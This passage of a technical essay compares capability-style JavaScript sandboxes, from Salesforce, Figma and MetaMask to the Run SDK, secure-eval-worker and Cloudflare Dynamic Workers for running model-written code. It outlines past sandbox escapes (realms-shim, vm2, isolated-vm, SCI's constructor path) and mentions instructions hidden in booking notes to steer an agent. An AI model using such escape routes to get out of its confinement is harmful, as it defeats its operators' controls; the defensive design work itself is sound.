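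BLD's low price was probably more a result of the chain's disuse than its cause. As one forum user wrote, BLD needed applications and people paying fees in them. Many other users blamed the token. They disliked the split between BLD and IST, and in the discussion of the 2025 fee plan, one asked why orchestration should raise BLD's price at all if contracts buy BLD and immediately exchange it for the tokens that other chains charge. The fall in BLD's price did contribute to the staff cuts, as Tribble's letter indicates.

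The evidence is better for the way Agoric went to market. It courted a very large group of programmers, then required a public vote before any of them could install a contract. The company asked for an exemption when it wanted to improve one of its own products. A curious JavaScript programmer could try a test network but could not release a small contract to real users over a weekend.

The programming model may also have discouraged developers, because knowing JavaScript is not enough to write for Agoric. Even the example contract that only returns the user's money involves invitations, seats, `harden` and the function `Far`, which marks an object that other vats may use. Programmers also have to plan for replies that come late or never, which caused problems for both QSTN and Agoric's own staff. It is hard to say how many people the model discouraged, because the approval rule turned developers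 away before they could show whether it suited them.

The original comparison was also weak because most of the 17 million people who knew JavaScript had no wish to write financial contracts. Those who did could learn Solidity, which has a similar syntax, and start where the customers and the money already were. Developers on Aptos and Sui learned a much less familiar language for the same reason.

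## Which other companies took up capability-style JavaScript, and which moved away?

Agoric built a platform and then had to look for developers. Salesforce, Figma and MetaMask already had popular products that outside developers wanted to extend, and each had to decide what third-party code could do inside its product.

### Salesforce wraps the page

Salesforce sells software for managing customers and sales. A page built with it may combine components from Salesforce, the customer's own programmers and firms that sell add-ons. Each supplier has a namespace, a short name that identifies its components. Salesforce's *Understand How LWS Architecture Affects Component Performance* describes what can happen if all the components share one JavaScript environment. If one component replaces the `toString` function that all objects inherit, code from every other supplier gets the wrong text.

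Salesforce's first barrier, Lightning Locker, resembled Caja's tamed document. Components received wrapped versions of `window`, `document` and the page's elements, and could access only elements they had created. Crisp, who runs the technical side of a firm that builds recruitment software on Salesforce, writes in *Lightning Locker vs. Lightning Web Security* that Locker also put proxies around data and checked each read and write.

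This caused compatibility and performance problems for developers. Libraries that expected the real `window` often failed, and Locker blocked all custom elements, the standard way to define new HTML tags. Locker could also be very slow, because layers of proxies could build up when a component passed an array of records to a table nested inside it. Crisp reports that a table with more than a few rows could freeze the browser for several minutes, even on a fast computer.

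### Salesforce gives each supplier a sandbox

Lightning Web Security (LWS), Locker's replacement, gives each namespace its own JavaScript environment and connects these environments with a membrane. Salesforce's *How Lightning Web Security Works* compares the environments to virtual machines on one computer. A supplier's library can change `Array.prototype` freely because no other namespace uses that copy. The same change would fail under SES, where all compartments share frozen built-ins.

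LWS replaces some browser functions with altered versions, which Salesforce calls distortions. A toy version of the one for `localStorage`, where a page can save text between visits, looks like this:

```js
const prefix = 'LSKey[c]';

const distortedStorage = {
  getItem: key => localStorage.getItem(prefix + key),
  setItem: (key, value) => localStorage.setItem(prefix + key, value)
};
```

`c` is the default namespace for a customer's own components. If the museum's component saves a setting called `theme`, the browser stores it as `LSKey[c]theme`. A ticket company's component can't read that setting by requesting `theme`, because LWS adds a different prefix to its requests. Cookies work similarly. LWS also cleans markup before a component adds it to shared parts of the page, and blocks a few functions that could run code outside the sandbox, such as `document.write`.

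The *Design Document* explains that the membrane only keeps the host's objects intact, and that any security policy has to come from the distortions. Salesforce therefore has to keep its distortions up to date as browsers add APIs. It already has distortions for two recent additions, `setHTMLUnsafe` and `fetchLater`.

LWS separates components from different suppliers but does little to limit what each component can do. According to Salesforce's *Security Anti-Patterns in Lightning Web Components* (2026), network requests work normally except to two internal addresses, though the browser's usual rules and the customer's own security policy still apply. A weather component, for example, could send any data it can read to any server that those rules and that policy allow.

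The new design also fails silently. Suppose the ticket company's component gives the museum's component a `ticket` object with a price of 12, and the museum's code changes the price to 6. The museum's code then reads 6 while the ticket company's code still reads 12, and no error appears. If the ticket company had hardened the object under SES, the assignment would have failed visibly. Salesforce calls this one of the hardest LWS behaviours to diagnose, and tells developers to change a copy and signal the change with an event.

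Salesforce gives library compatibility and speed as the main advantages of Lightning Web Security (LWS) over Locker. *How Lightning Web Security Compares to Lightning Locker* attributes the speed to the absence of secure wrappers. Salesforce's account of the architecture has a proxy wherever an object crosses between sandboxes, so Crisp is wrong to write that LWS uses no proxies at all. The speed gain presumably comes from code that stays inside its own namespace. A few thousand proxies add almost no delay, but with tens of thousands the delay becomes noticeable, and a component may run worse than it did under Locker. Salesforce gives no timings for either case. It recommends processing large data sets on the server, or converting the data to text and back so that the copy belongs to the component's own sandbox.

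Salesforce's *Security for Lightning Components* now calls Locker the "legacy architecture", and its *Lightning Web Security in LWR Sites* says that sites built on the company's newer web runtime use LWS instead. Locker still runs for customers who have LWS switched off. Going back to Locker is difficult because a customer has to switch all its components together. Salesforce's *Using LWS-Only Features* warns that once one component imports a module from another namespace, which only LWS allows, the customer can't return to Locker to fix a different component that LWS has broken.

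Salesforce would like browsers to do more of this work. *Introducing ShadowRealm* (Balter, 2022) described the proposed feature as a building block for systems like LWS, which helps explain why Salesforce paid for work on it. However, LWS reached customers without ShadowRealm.

### Figma moves plugins into an interpreter

Figma is a browser-based design tool. Its plugins read and change a user's drawings, so a hostile plugin could damage them or steal unpublished work. Figma first confined plugins with a system based on Realms. *Figma Plugins*, an essay by the developer of two map plugins, calls this a "big misstep" that people quickly found insecure.

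The library was presumably realms-shim, in which four complete sandbox escapes became known in September 2019. The first became public on Saturday 14 September, and an Agoric engineer fixed it that afternoon. Contributors reported the other three over the next eight days. Warner and his colleagues coordinated with the library's known users before releasing the remaining fixes on 2 October. The GitHub Advisory Database's *Sandbox Breakout in realms-shim* (2019) lists one of these flaws as critical.

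Figma moved its plugins from the repaired library to QuickJS, a small JavaScript engine. Programmers can compile QuickJS to WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers run in its own block of memory. The browser's JavaScript engine runs QuickJS, which runs the plugin.

In one of the realms-shim escapes, guest code used a stray host error to reach the host's built-ins. Inside QuickJS, a plugin's objects are bytes in the interpreter's memory, so following an error's prototypes leads only to QuickJS's own `Object`. Even the interpreter's real `eval` only runs more code in the interpreter. To reach the browser, a plugin would need either a bug in QuickJS that also let it escape WebAssembly's memory or a mistake in the functions Figma provides for editing drawings.

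The plugin can still do only what those functions allow, so Figma kept the capability rule at the boundary between host and plugin. But it gave up the direct object sharing that makes compartments fast and convenient.

The map developer found that QuickJS produced "truly impenetrable errors" and often had to guess what had gone wrong, whereas browsers have very good debugging tools. The plugins also felt slow, though the developer admits that map data is heavier than most drawings. *Figma Plugin*, a student thesis, explains that plugin authors have to split their code, with the part that edits the drawing running in the sandbox and any buttons and forms running in a separate iframe.

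The system has worked well enough to attract many authors. The developer's main map plugin had 11,300 listed users, and the developer could not name another website with such open community plugins.

The same essay describes two more companies that chose stronger isolation over shared objects. Observable, which makes interactive notebooks, runs each user's code in an iframe and gives every user a separate subdomain. Val Town, which runs people's scripts on its servers, first tried to confine them inside Node.js. Those attempts kept failing, so it moved the scripts to a separate process running Deno, an alternative to Node.js that can deny a program access to files or the network.

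### MetaMask puts a sandbox inside a sandbox

MetaMask is a browser extension that holds the keys to its users' cryptocurrency. Its owner, Consensys, wanted to let outsiders add features, such as support for another blockchain, through small programs called Snaps. Each Snap runs in a sandbox, and one that escaped could take all of a user's cryptocurrency.

*MetaMask Snaps*, by the blockchain auditing firm OtterSec, describes three layers of protection. An iframe surrounds everything, LavaMoat limits the packages that make up the sandbox itself, and the Snap runs inside SES. A Snap that exploited a flaw in SES alone would still be inside the iframe.

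MetaMask's *About Snaps* says that a Snap has no capabilities by default. Each Snap lists the permissions it requests, and the user grants them at installation. A Snap can never read the recovery phrase, the list of words from which the wallet derives its keys, but with permission it can derive keys for other kinds of blockchain. MetaMask also shuts down a Snap that takes more than 60 seconds to handle one request, which limits the harm an endless loop can do.

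MetaMask's *Snaps execution environment* explains that Snaps have no access to a web page or to Node.js's built-in modules. They show information through MetaMask's own dialogs and screens, and many need a companion website. Libraries that expect a page won't run, but Snap authors are mostly writing new programs, so this is a smaller problem for them than it was for Caja's gadget authors.

Snaps also need MetaMask's approval. MetaMask's *Get allowlisted* requires public source code, publication on npm (the main registry of JavaScript packages) and a security scan, plus an outside audit for any Snap that manages keys. The sandbox cannot replace that audit, because a Snap with permission to derive keys and use the network could send the keys to a thief without breaking the sandbox's rules.

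When Consensys launched Snaps in 2023, there were 34, all audited. Nine months later MetaMask counted 55 Snaps by outside developers and more than 900,000 installations. The number of users was probably smaller, since one person can install several Snaps. MetaMask then dropped the audit requirement for Snaps that don't manage keys. Consensys had promised to replace manual approval with a permissionless system, but MetaMask's instructions still describe the allowlist.

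Least Authority's *MetaMask Snaps Final Audit Report* reviewed the sandbox itself, to test whether a Snap could escape SES or the iframe, steal the wallet's internal data, or get endowments that the user had not approved. Reviews of single Snaps are narrower. Consensys Diligence's *Metamask* (2025) examined a Snap that handles wallet permissions, but not the outside packages it used. MetaMask later removed one of those packages, a library called viem. The reviewers, like MetaMask, belong to Consensys, so the audit was not fully independent.

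MetaMask still maintains the sandbox. Socket's *@metamask/snaps-execution-environments* lists version 10.3.0 in December 2025, and MetaMask's *Changelog* lists releases up to version 11.1.1, including updates to newer releases of SES and LavaMoat.

### What does a LavaMoat policy contain?

The code that most threatens a wallet may be in the packages it includes. A modern JavaScript application can contain hundreds of npm packages, many of which its programmers have never read, and each package normally has all the application's authority.

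MetaMask created LavaMoat to give each package its own compartment and a list of what it may use. Suppose the museum's ticket page uses a package called `price-feed`, which in turn uses `date-words`. The policy file might look like this:

```json
{
  "resources": {
    "price-feed": {
      "globals": { "fetch": true, "console.warn": true },
      "packages": { "price-feed>date-words": true }
    },
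    "price-feed>date-words": {
      "globals": { "navigator.language": true }
    }
  }
}
```

`price-feed` can use the network, print warnings and import `date-words`. `date-words` can read the browser's language setting but nothing else about the browser. The value `true` lets a package read a global. To change one, a package needs the value `"write"`, which reviewers can spot more easily. In Node.js programs, a `builtin` field also lists the built-in modules a package may import. The name `price-feed>date-words` records that the application includes `date-words` through `price-feed`, so another package named `date-words` can't take over its permissions.

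LavaMoat generates the file by scanning what each package's code appears to use. This makes it practical for old code, but the scan can miss things because JavaScript is so flexible. Programmers put corrections in a second file, which overrides the first. LavaMoat's *Using Policies* warns that forbidding `console.log` has no effect if `console` is allowed, because permission for the whole object includes everything in it. The programmer has to forbid `console` and then allow the parts that the package needs.

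A policy controls which functions a package can access, but not how the package uses them. For example, `price-feed` needs prices from only one server, but its permission to use `fetch` lets it contact others. The museum could give it a narrower function, as the portal did with `getForecast`, but someone would have to write it.

Some permissions are much broader than they look. The policy in OtterSec's *Supply chain attacks* lets one of MetaMask's packages call `document.createElement`, which returns a page element that leads to `window`. LavaMoat can reduce this risk by "scuttling", which disables much of the real global object. In Node.js, `process` is just as risky, because it can start other programs. LavaMoat's *Reviewing Policy* points out that a package may need only `process.env`, which holds the program's settings, while the scan grants all of `process`, so the reviewer has to notice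 this and narrow the permission.

### Would LavaMoat have stopped the npm attacks?

In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of several popular npm packages, including chalk, which colours text in a terminal. On a web page, the code checked for a cryptocurrency wallet and replaced `fetch` with its own version. It then changed the addresses in payments to similar-looking ones that belonged to the attacker, so that victims would be less likely to notice. The attacker earned only about $1,000 in the first two days.

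In *How to survive supply-chain attacks*, Obici tested this code against LavaMoat. He generated a policy from the last clean version, chalk 5.6.0, and that version needed only two facts about the user's browser. Under that policy, the malicious version 5.6.1 failed with an error as soon as it tried to replace `fetch`. It also had no permission to reach the wallet.

If a programmer installs the malicious version before generating the policy, LavaMoat may record the access the malware needs as permitted. The new entries would look alarming for a package that colours text, but someone has to read them to notice. Obici also recommends fixing the exact version of every package, which would have kept the bad release out of existing projects with much less work. OtterSec, Obici's firm, audited LavaMoat's plugin for the packaging tool Webpack in late 2024 and found ways to get around the protection.

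Other attacks start before the application runs, so a run-time policy can't prevent them. npm lets a package run a script during installation with all the permissions of the user's account. The Shai-Hulud worm, which also spread in September 2025, used such scripts to steal passwords and access keys from developers' computers and to publish infected versions of their packages. LavaMoat has a separate tool that blocks install scripts unless the project has approved them. The tool also adds a package whose install script makes installation fail if it runs, so developers notice if someone accidentally removes the setting that blocks scripts.

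In early 2026 Socket warned of SANDWORM_MODE, a similar npm worm that hijacked automated build systems and tampered with AI tools. The script blocker would stop such a worm only if it started from an install script. If it started when a build tool loaded an infected package, the build tool, not just the finished application, would have to run under a LavaMoat policy. A package that was malicious from its first release is even harder to defend against, because there is no clean version from which to generate a policy.

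LavaMoat would therefore have stopped the chalk attack in an application with an up-to-date, reviewed policy, and its script blocker would have stopped Shai-Hulud, but neither protection works if a team approves every change without reading it.

### Moddable and the device makers

Moddable's customers make small devices whose owners may want to install programs, such as a light bulb that blinks in Morse code. The XS engine has built-in compartments that isolate these programs, and each program can use only the modules that the manufacturer chose. This restriction breaks little existing software because few people have older programs for such devices. Moddable still offers compartments, but it is unclear how many devices on sale use them to run programs from outsiders.

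### Imposed rules, broken code or a paid maintainer?

| Case | Boundary | Who requires it | Cost to developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce, Lightning Locker | Wrappers around the page and data | Salesforce | Libraries failed and some tables froze | Largely replaced by LWS |
| Salesforce, LWS | A JavaScript environment for each supplier, joined by a membrane | Salesforce | Silent failures, and delays with very large data | In use |
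| Figma, first system | A system based on Realms | Figma | Unclear | Dropped as insecure |
| Figma, second system | An interpreter in WebAssembly, with an iframe for buttons and forms | Figma | Obscure errors and slower code | In use |
| MetaMask Snaps | SES and LavaMoat inside an iframe | MetaMask | No web page, and approval before release | In use, with 55 outside Snaps after nine months |
| LavaMoat | A compartment for each package | The application's own team | Reviewing the policy after each update | In use at MetaMask and elsewhere |
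| Moddable | Compartments built into the engine | The device's manufacturer | Only the modules the manufacturer allows | Available, but the number of devices is unclear |

Almost none of the guests in the table could choose whether to use the sandbox. Salesforce, Figma and MetaMask each controlled something that outsiders wanted to reach, and code that ignored their rules did not run. This explains how the sandboxes got users, but not which ones lasted, because Salesforce imposed Locker just as firmly as LWS. LavaMoat is the only one that teams adopt voluntarily. Obici describes LavaMoat's adopters as leaders in "web3", the blockchain industry, where one bad package can be used to steal money directly. Teams with less to lose may not think the reviews are worth the trouble.

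Incompatibility with existing code explains Salesforce's change well, because its customers wanted to use ordinary libraries and Locker prevented many of them from working. It does not explain Figma's change, because Figma replaced its sandbox for security and the new one was harder to work with. Incompatibility was not a serious obstacle for MetaMask's Snaps or Moddable's devices either, since most of their guest code was new. LavaMoat has to run a lot of old code, so it bases each policy on what that code already does. MetaMask and Moddable, the two companies that kept Hardened JavaScript for outsiders' programs, also avoided giving those programs a web page, which had caused Caja and Locker much of their trouble.

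Every surviving sandbox is backed by a company that earns money from the product the sandbox protects. Money seems to be necessary, but it doesn't seem to determine which design a company keeps, since Salesforce could afford to maintain Locker and Google could have afforded to maintain Caja. Figma's choice also left it with less of the sandbox to maintain, because other people develop QuickJS and browser makers maintain WebAssembly and iframes.

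SES depends on a smaller group. Socket shows about 278,000 downloads a week, many of them probably automatic, but the library's own description names only MetaMask and Agoric as organisations that rely on it. Agoric has already had to cut its staff.

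## How is JavaScript written by AI sandboxed today?

Caja's gadgets, Figma's plugins and MetaMask's Snaps were programs that one person wrote and many people ran. Language models have added another kind of guest code, a few lines of JavaScript written for a single request. The host runs this code seconds later, usually before anyone has read it, and then discards it.

### Why do models write programs instead of calling tools?

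An agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a task in several steps. Most agents act through tool calls. The model outputs a function's name and arguments in a special format, and the agent runs the function and returns the result to the model as text. Many services describe their functions to agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

Suppose the museum's staff ask an agent which schools have booked a visit for next week without paying. One tool lists the bookings and another looks up a payment. With 40 bookings, the model has to request 40 payments and read every result, although most of that work is copying booking numbers from one call to the next. A model that can write code needs only one program:

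```js
const bookings = await museum.listBookings('next week');
const unpaid = [];
for (const booking of bookings) {
  const payment = await museum.getPayment(booking.id);
  if (!payment) unpaid.push(booking.school);
}
return unpaid;
```

The model then reads only the final list. Varda and Pai recommended this approach in *Code Mode* in September 2025, on behalf of Cloudflare, a company that runs other people's websites and programs on its servers. They add that models have seen code from millions of real projects but have seen tool calls mostly in contrived training examples. Cloudflare credits the idea to an earlier project, CodeAct, and labels its own package for it experimental.

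The quickest way for the museum to run the program is to pass its text to `eval`. Kapoor (2026) warns in *Introducing Run SDK* that the code then has the same access as the application around it. On the museum's server, that could include the database password, every visitor's records and the ability to start other programs, although the program above needs only two functions.

This can go wrong even if the model isn't malicious. Varda, Pai and Gupta point out in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that a hostile user can ask the model for harmful code. A school could also hide instructions for the model in the notes on its booking. Moving the program to a worker thread is not enough. Collina (2026) writes in *secure-eval-worker* that a worker keeps heavy computation away from the main program, but starts with wide access to Node.js unless the programmer removes it.

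### vm2 and the shared heap

For years, Node.js programmers usually ran untrusted code in a package called vm2. *Heaps of Built-ins* (Haynes, 2026) counts more than twenty documented escapes from vm2 before it was deprecated.

He traces them all to vm2's design, which kept guest and host objects in the same heap and tried to separate them with proxies and altered prototypes. Such a barrier has to catch every reference that crosses it, including those no programmer passes on purpose, like the host errors that broke realms-shim. A guest that gets one unwrapped host object can follow its properties to the host's `Function` and run code with the host's authority. Each time a repair closed one path, researchers found another.

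SES also keeps guest and host in one heap, so part of this criticism applies to it. After `lockdown`, a leaked built-in object is much less useful to an attacker, but a leaked reference to a powerful object such as Node's `process` would be as dangerous as in vm2.

It is unclear how actively anyone maintains vm2 now, but people choosing a sandbox still come across it. *JavaScript Sandboxing Research* (Willison, March 2026) describes a comparison that the coding agent Claude Code made for Willison, which included vm2 among the prominent packages.

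Another package in that comparison, isolated-vm, avoids the shared heap by giving each guest its own isolate, an instance of the V8 engine with a separate heap and built-ins, so no chain of properties leads from the guest's objects to the host's. Haynes reports more than a million downloads a week, and the agent framework Mastra uses it to run model-written programs.

Data still has to be copied in and out, so the copying code is part of the barrier. In August 2026 Haynes's company, Endor Labs, disclosed a critical flaw in that code, which is written in C++. The code checked the type of a guest's value, but a getter could change the value after the check. ADsafe had made the same mistake years earlier with objects that passed for text. V8 still kept the heaps separate, but a guest could take control of the host's execution through the copying code. The maintainer soon released a fix.

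### SCI and the functions nobody thought dangerous

SCI is an interpreter for the programming language Clojure that can run on Java's virtual machine or a JavaScript engine. The host lists the functions that guest code may use. The default list looks cautious, since it includes no functions for reading or writing files and blocks direct access to JavaScript's global variables.

On 17 November 2026, Borkent, who wrote SCI, warned against relying on its sandbox in JavaScript. *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* explains that a few basic functions on the default list can read any property of a JavaScript value. A string's `constructor` property leads to `String`, and from there to `Function`. The museum's entrance script could have taken nearly the same path in 2007. On Node.js, this path lets guest code start any program on the computer.

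The list controlled what a guest could name, but the guest's authority also included everything it could reach from those names. Reading the list would not have revealed the problem, because functions that get an item from an array don't look like a way to run code.

Borkent kept these functions because existing Clojure programs depend on them. He had also polled users and found that everyone who used SCI as a sandbox ran it on Java, where this problem does not arise. He made hosts responsible for securing the JavaScript version. A host can start Node.js with a setting that stops `eval` and `Function` from running text. It can also replace the risky functions with stricter ones, but a version that accepts only arrays is still unsafe, because arrays have a `constructor` too.

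### Run SDK puts an interpreter in a worker

Vercel, a web hosting company, released the Run SDK in August 2026. Like Figma, it runs guest code in the small QuickJS engine instead of the host's own. Kapoor explains that each program gets its own QuickJS environment in a worker and cannot reach Node.js or the network directly. The application then adds named functions. For the unpaid bookings, the museum could write:

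```js
import { run } from 'run';

const result = await run({
  source: generatedCode,
  hostFunctions: {
    museum: {
      listBookings: async week => bookings.forWeek(week),
      getPayment: async id => payments.forBooking(id)
    }
  }
});
```

When the program calls `museum.getPayment`, the SDK serializes the booking number and sends it to the application. The application runs the real function and sends back a copy of the result. The `payments` object and its database password never enter the sandbox.

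Only data passes between the host and the sandboxed program, so the program cannot receive a live object. It gets a booking as a record containing a number, without a working `cancel` function. To cancel the booking, the program would have to send that number to another host function. This has the same problem as the Unix command `cp`, because the host uses its own authority to act on whatever the program names.

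Kapoor's first example has this weakness. The generated program asks for the orders of `customer_123`, and the host function fetches the orders of any customer whose number it receives. A program that asked for `customer_124` would get those too. Kapoor does tell programmers that host functions must make their usual authorization checks. The museum can avoid the check by fixing the number before the program starts. If a teacher from one school is using the agent, this is enough:

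```js
const forSchool = schoolId => ({
  listBookings: async () => bookings.forSchool(schoolId)
});

const hostFunctions = { museum: forSchool(teacher.schoolId) };
```

The program can now call `museum.listBookings()`, but it cannot request information about another school. Kapoor similarly prefers a function that refunds one order to a general function for sending requests, because the narrower function gives the application a clear place to check the user and the order.

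The SDK can also pause for a person's decision. Suppose the program tries to refund a booking. The host function interrupts the program, and the application receives a signed token to save with the request for approval. The worker can shut down in the meantime. Once someone approves, the SDK runs the program again from the beginning, but calls that had already finished return their recorded results instead of running again.

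The museum can withdraw access during a run by making its own functions reject further calls. It can also set time and memory limits, which compartments lack. Inside QuickJS, the SDK hardens the built-in prototypes and disables `eval`. Both measures resemble `lockdown`, but they apply to the guest's own interpreter, whose built-ins the host doesn't share.

### secure-eval-worker takes permissions away from Node.js

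Platformatic, which makes tools for Node.js, followed in September 2026 with secure-eval-worker. It runs the guest directly on V8 in a new Node.js worker and restricts the worker with Node's permission system. While the Run SDK adds functions to an engine that has no files or network, secure-eval-worker starts with an environment that has both and relies on Node.js to block access to them.

The guest receives one argument, `input`, and any environment variables and host functions the application chooses. It can also use timers and whichever of Node's built-in modules its permissions allow. The library copies values between host and guest and does not allow shared memory, so the guest cannot use a `SharedArrayBuffer` as a precise clock. Host functions appear as read-only globals, so the guest cannot replace `records.find` with a fake.

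A guest can also stay alive and answer messages. Collina's example happens to be a counter:

```js
await counter.request({ type: 'increment', amount: 2 });
```

The museum cannot pass either gate's script a reference to `up` or `down`, so it would have to share them as messages, as with the iframes of 2007.

The library stops the whole worker if an answer takes too long, because nothing can safely interrupt JavaScript in the middle of a calculation. The application can also stop the worker to revoke every power at once. To revoke a single power, the application has to make the host function refuse calls, as with the Run SDK.

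Collina writes that the permission system and worker threads "don't fully isolate malicious code", since the workers share a process with the host. For risky code from many customers, he recommends running the whole arrangement inside a separate sandboxed process or container, which gives a company two barriers to maintain.

### Cloudflare passes live references

Cloudflare has run its customers' programs, called Workers, in V8 isolates for about eight years. In September 2025 it let a Worker start another Worker from code supplied at runtime, and in March 2026 it made the feature more widely available (Cloudflare, *Dynamic Workers, now in open beta*, 2026).

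A generated Worker receives an object called `env`, whose contents the parent chooses. Some of them may be bindings, objects that connect the guest to a service without giving it the address or the password. Cloudflare's *Bindings* gives the example of an agent that may post in only one chat room. The museum could use the same pattern for the screen in its lobby:

```js
export class NoticeBoard extends WorkerEntrypoint {
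  async post(text) {
    const { board, key } = this.ctx.props;
    await sendNotice(key, board, text);
  }
}

const lobby = ctx.exports.NoticeBoard({
  props: { board: 'lobby', key: noticeKey }
});

const worker = env.LOADER.load({
  compatibilityDate: '2026-10-14',
  mainModule: 'agent.js',
  modules: { 'agent.js': generatedCode },
  env: { BOARD: lobby },
  globalOutbound: null
});
```

The generated program can call `env.BOARD.post('Closed on Monday')`. `env.BOARD` is a stub that forwards each call to the museum's own Worker, where `post` runs. `props` also stays in that Worker, so the program cannot see the key or choose a different board. Stubs have no global names to guess, so a program can get one only by being given it.

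Cloudflare's protocol uses the same system of numbered connections and stand-ins as Endo, and the two share an ancestor. Cloudflare calls the security model object capabilities and traces its protocol to CapTP, which the E language used to pass object references between computers.

References can therefore travel in both directions. In the chat room that Varda and colleagues describe, an agent subscribes to new messages by passing in a callback function and gets back an object that it can use to end the subscription. The two copying systems could not pass either one as a working object. An agent can also pass on less access than it holds. If it has a stub that can read and write, it could create a read-only object and pass that to another program it can call.

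Cloudflare disposes of a stub received as an argument when the call returns. This saves memory but doesn't reliably revoke access, because the recipient can duplicate the stub first and keep the duplicate. To cut off the lobby screen, the museum would add a switch to `post`, much like the revocable forwarder for the weather forecast. Every call runs the museum's code, so the switch takes effect immediately.

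A guest gets only what the host hands it, except for network access. Cloudflare's *Dynamic Workers* explains that if the programmer leaves out `globalOutbound`, the guest inherits its parent's network access, which is usually the whole public internet. The last setting in the museum's code prevents this. A programmer who forgets that line gives the guest ambient authority, and the mistake may go unnoticed because the generated program will work just as well.

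A host can also let requests through and inspect them. It can add a password to each outgoing request, so the guest never learns the password. But Varda and colleagues consider filtering harder than writing a narrow interface, because the filter has to interpret every header and parameter of a service well enough to determine what a request will do. With an interface, the programmer writes only the operations that the guest may use.

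Varda and Pai claim that with bindings an AI "cannot possibly write code that leaks any keys". That is true of keys, but the code could still leak private data. If the program could read the bookings as well as post to the lobby, it could display the name of every school that owes money, even though each binding is narrow.

The bindings can also contain mistakes. One of Cloudflare's examples divides a shared store among customers by starting every key with `customer-`, the customer's number and a colon. This works for ordinary numbers, but if a platform let customers choose identifiers that contain colons, customer `7` could ask for the key `x:settings` and read the settings of customer `7:x`.

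The barrier beneath all this is V8, a large and complicated program. Varda and colleagues admit that V8 has security bugs more often than the hypervisors that separate virtual machines. Cloudflare responds by patching V8 quickly, running a second sandbox around the first, and moving suspicious customers away from others. A company that runs isolates on its own servers would have to supply those defences itself.

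Isolates are attractive because they start faster and use less memory than containers, which package a program with its own Linux environment. Varda and colleagues put an isolate's start-up time at a few milliseconds and its memory at a few megabytes, compared with hundreds of each for a container. A host can therefore give each generated program a new isolate and discard it afterwards, while companies that use containers may be tempted to reuse one for several tasks because starting a new one is slow. Zite, whose customers build business applications by chatting with a model, gives each automation its own Dynamic Worker and says it handles millions of requests a day this way.

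### The Endo Familiar writes its own wrapper

In all three products, a human programmer decides how narrow each function should be. The Decentralized Cooperation Foundation demonstrated a different approach in April 2026 with the Endo Familiar. Its agent starts with access to one directory, writes code for a read-only view of that directory, and then receives the view as a new, narrower capability.

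Such a view can be very short. This is a toy version, in the style of Endo:

```js
const readOnly = directory => harden({
  list: () => E(directory).list(),
  readText: name => E(directory).readText(name)
});
```

The view limits only a program that does not also hold the original. An agent with both references can still write to the directory, but it can give a second agent only the view and ask it to summarise the files. The second agent then cannot change the files, even if one of them contains instructions to do so.

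If the model accidentally included a function that writes, it would be a security problem for this wrapper, but the host can limit the damage by running the wrapper's code in a compartment whose only endowment is the directory. Even a hostile wrapper then cannot give anyone access to files elsewhere or to the network. Maffeis and colleagues proved this rule against amplification for their version of Cajita. Running the wrapper with plain `eval` would not impose this limit.

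If `directory` also had a function that returned a subdirectory, the view would have to wrap the subdirectory too, or the second agent could write to it. The model would then be writing a small membrane, which is much easier to get wrong than two forwarding functions.

The Familiar is a proof of concept, and one demonstration cannot show how often a model would make that mistake. The foundation reportedly has a grant from the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit, but the amount and purpose are unclear. The institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers funding, private computing and workspace to projects in those two fields, so the Familiar would be a plausible candidate.

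### How far has the capability idea spread?

| System | What the guest starts with | What crosses the boundary | Can the guest pass on a narrower live reference? | How the host revokes access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run SDK | QuickJS and named functions | Copied data | No | Its functions refuse, or it ends the run |
| secure-eval-worker | A restricted Node.js worker, `input` and named functions | Copied data | No | Its functions refuse, or it stops the worker |
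| Cloudflare Dynamic Workers | An isolate, its bindings, and the network unless the host blocks it | Data and stubs | Yes | Its methods refuse, or it ends the connection |
| Endo | Frozen built-ins and endowments | Direct references, or stand-ins between processes | Yes | A forwarder or membrane that it can switch off |

The makers of the three commercial systems now give programmers almost the same advice that Miller and Shapiro gave for Solitaire. The guest should start with little or nothing, and the application should give it a few narrow functions. Two of them also use the older term "capability". Collina calls his host functions "capability-oriented design", and Varda (2025) writes in *Sandboxing in Cloudflare Workers* that people increasingly see capabilities as the right model for AI-generated code.

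These opinions come from people with a product to offer, and most companies may not share them yet. Varda and colleagues acknowledge that most people who sandbox agents use containers. A container gives the program a whole operating system, which some agents need. Lu and Wang (2026), in *Building the agentic cloud*, mention agents that install packages and run terminal commands, although they expect most agents to need only something lighter. The Run SDK and secure-eval-worker are also only a few months old, so attackers have had little time to test them.

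None of the three makers mentions building on Hardened JavaScript, and Willison's note does not list it among the options. Cloudflare's engineers knew the people behind it. When Jasvir Nagra, who had worked on Caja, started a mailing-list discussion of Cloudflare's new protocol, *capnweb* (2025), Miller and Endo's Kris Kowal joined in. Kenton Varda, who designed the protocol, told them he had not adopted OCapN, the standard that Endo's developers were working on, because he needed to match Cloudflare's existing system exactly and keep the code small for browsers. He said he also had not realised that working versions of OCapN existed.

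There is also a technical reason to do without SES. A program that lists unpaid bookings makes a few dozen calls and returns one result, so copying data adds little overhead, and the host can limit the program's time and memory. Because the model writes each program from scratch, nobody has to make old libraries work inside the sandbox.

Copying is more limiting when one agent delegates work to another. In the Run SDK or secure-eval-worker, the first agent has no live reference to restrict and pass on, so the application's programmer has to anticipate each way the work might be divided and write a function for it. With Cloudflare's stubs and Endo's references, the agent can divide the work itself at runtime.

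## Does it cost less to impose capability discipline on code that AI writes?

Caja and Lightning Locker created so much work for developers mainly because existing libraries broke inside them. A program that a model writes for a single request is new, so it should require less of this work. Someone still has to write narrow functions, decide which program gets them, and defend the boundary, and using AI to write the program does not make all of those tasks easier.

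### New code and old libraries

A host can give a model a list of the available functions before the model writes any code. No published test appears to measure how well models write code for Hardened JavaScript, so the evidence comes from other languages and sandboxes.

Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, gave three open models 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools for billing, calendars, support and similar work. In one arrangement, the model made ordinary tool calls. In another, it wrote scripts using short declarations of the available functions. The scripts saved many tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes and that largely determine its running cost:

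| Model | Success with tool calls | Success with scripts | Success with scripts but no result descriptions | Tokens saved by scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 70% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 90% |

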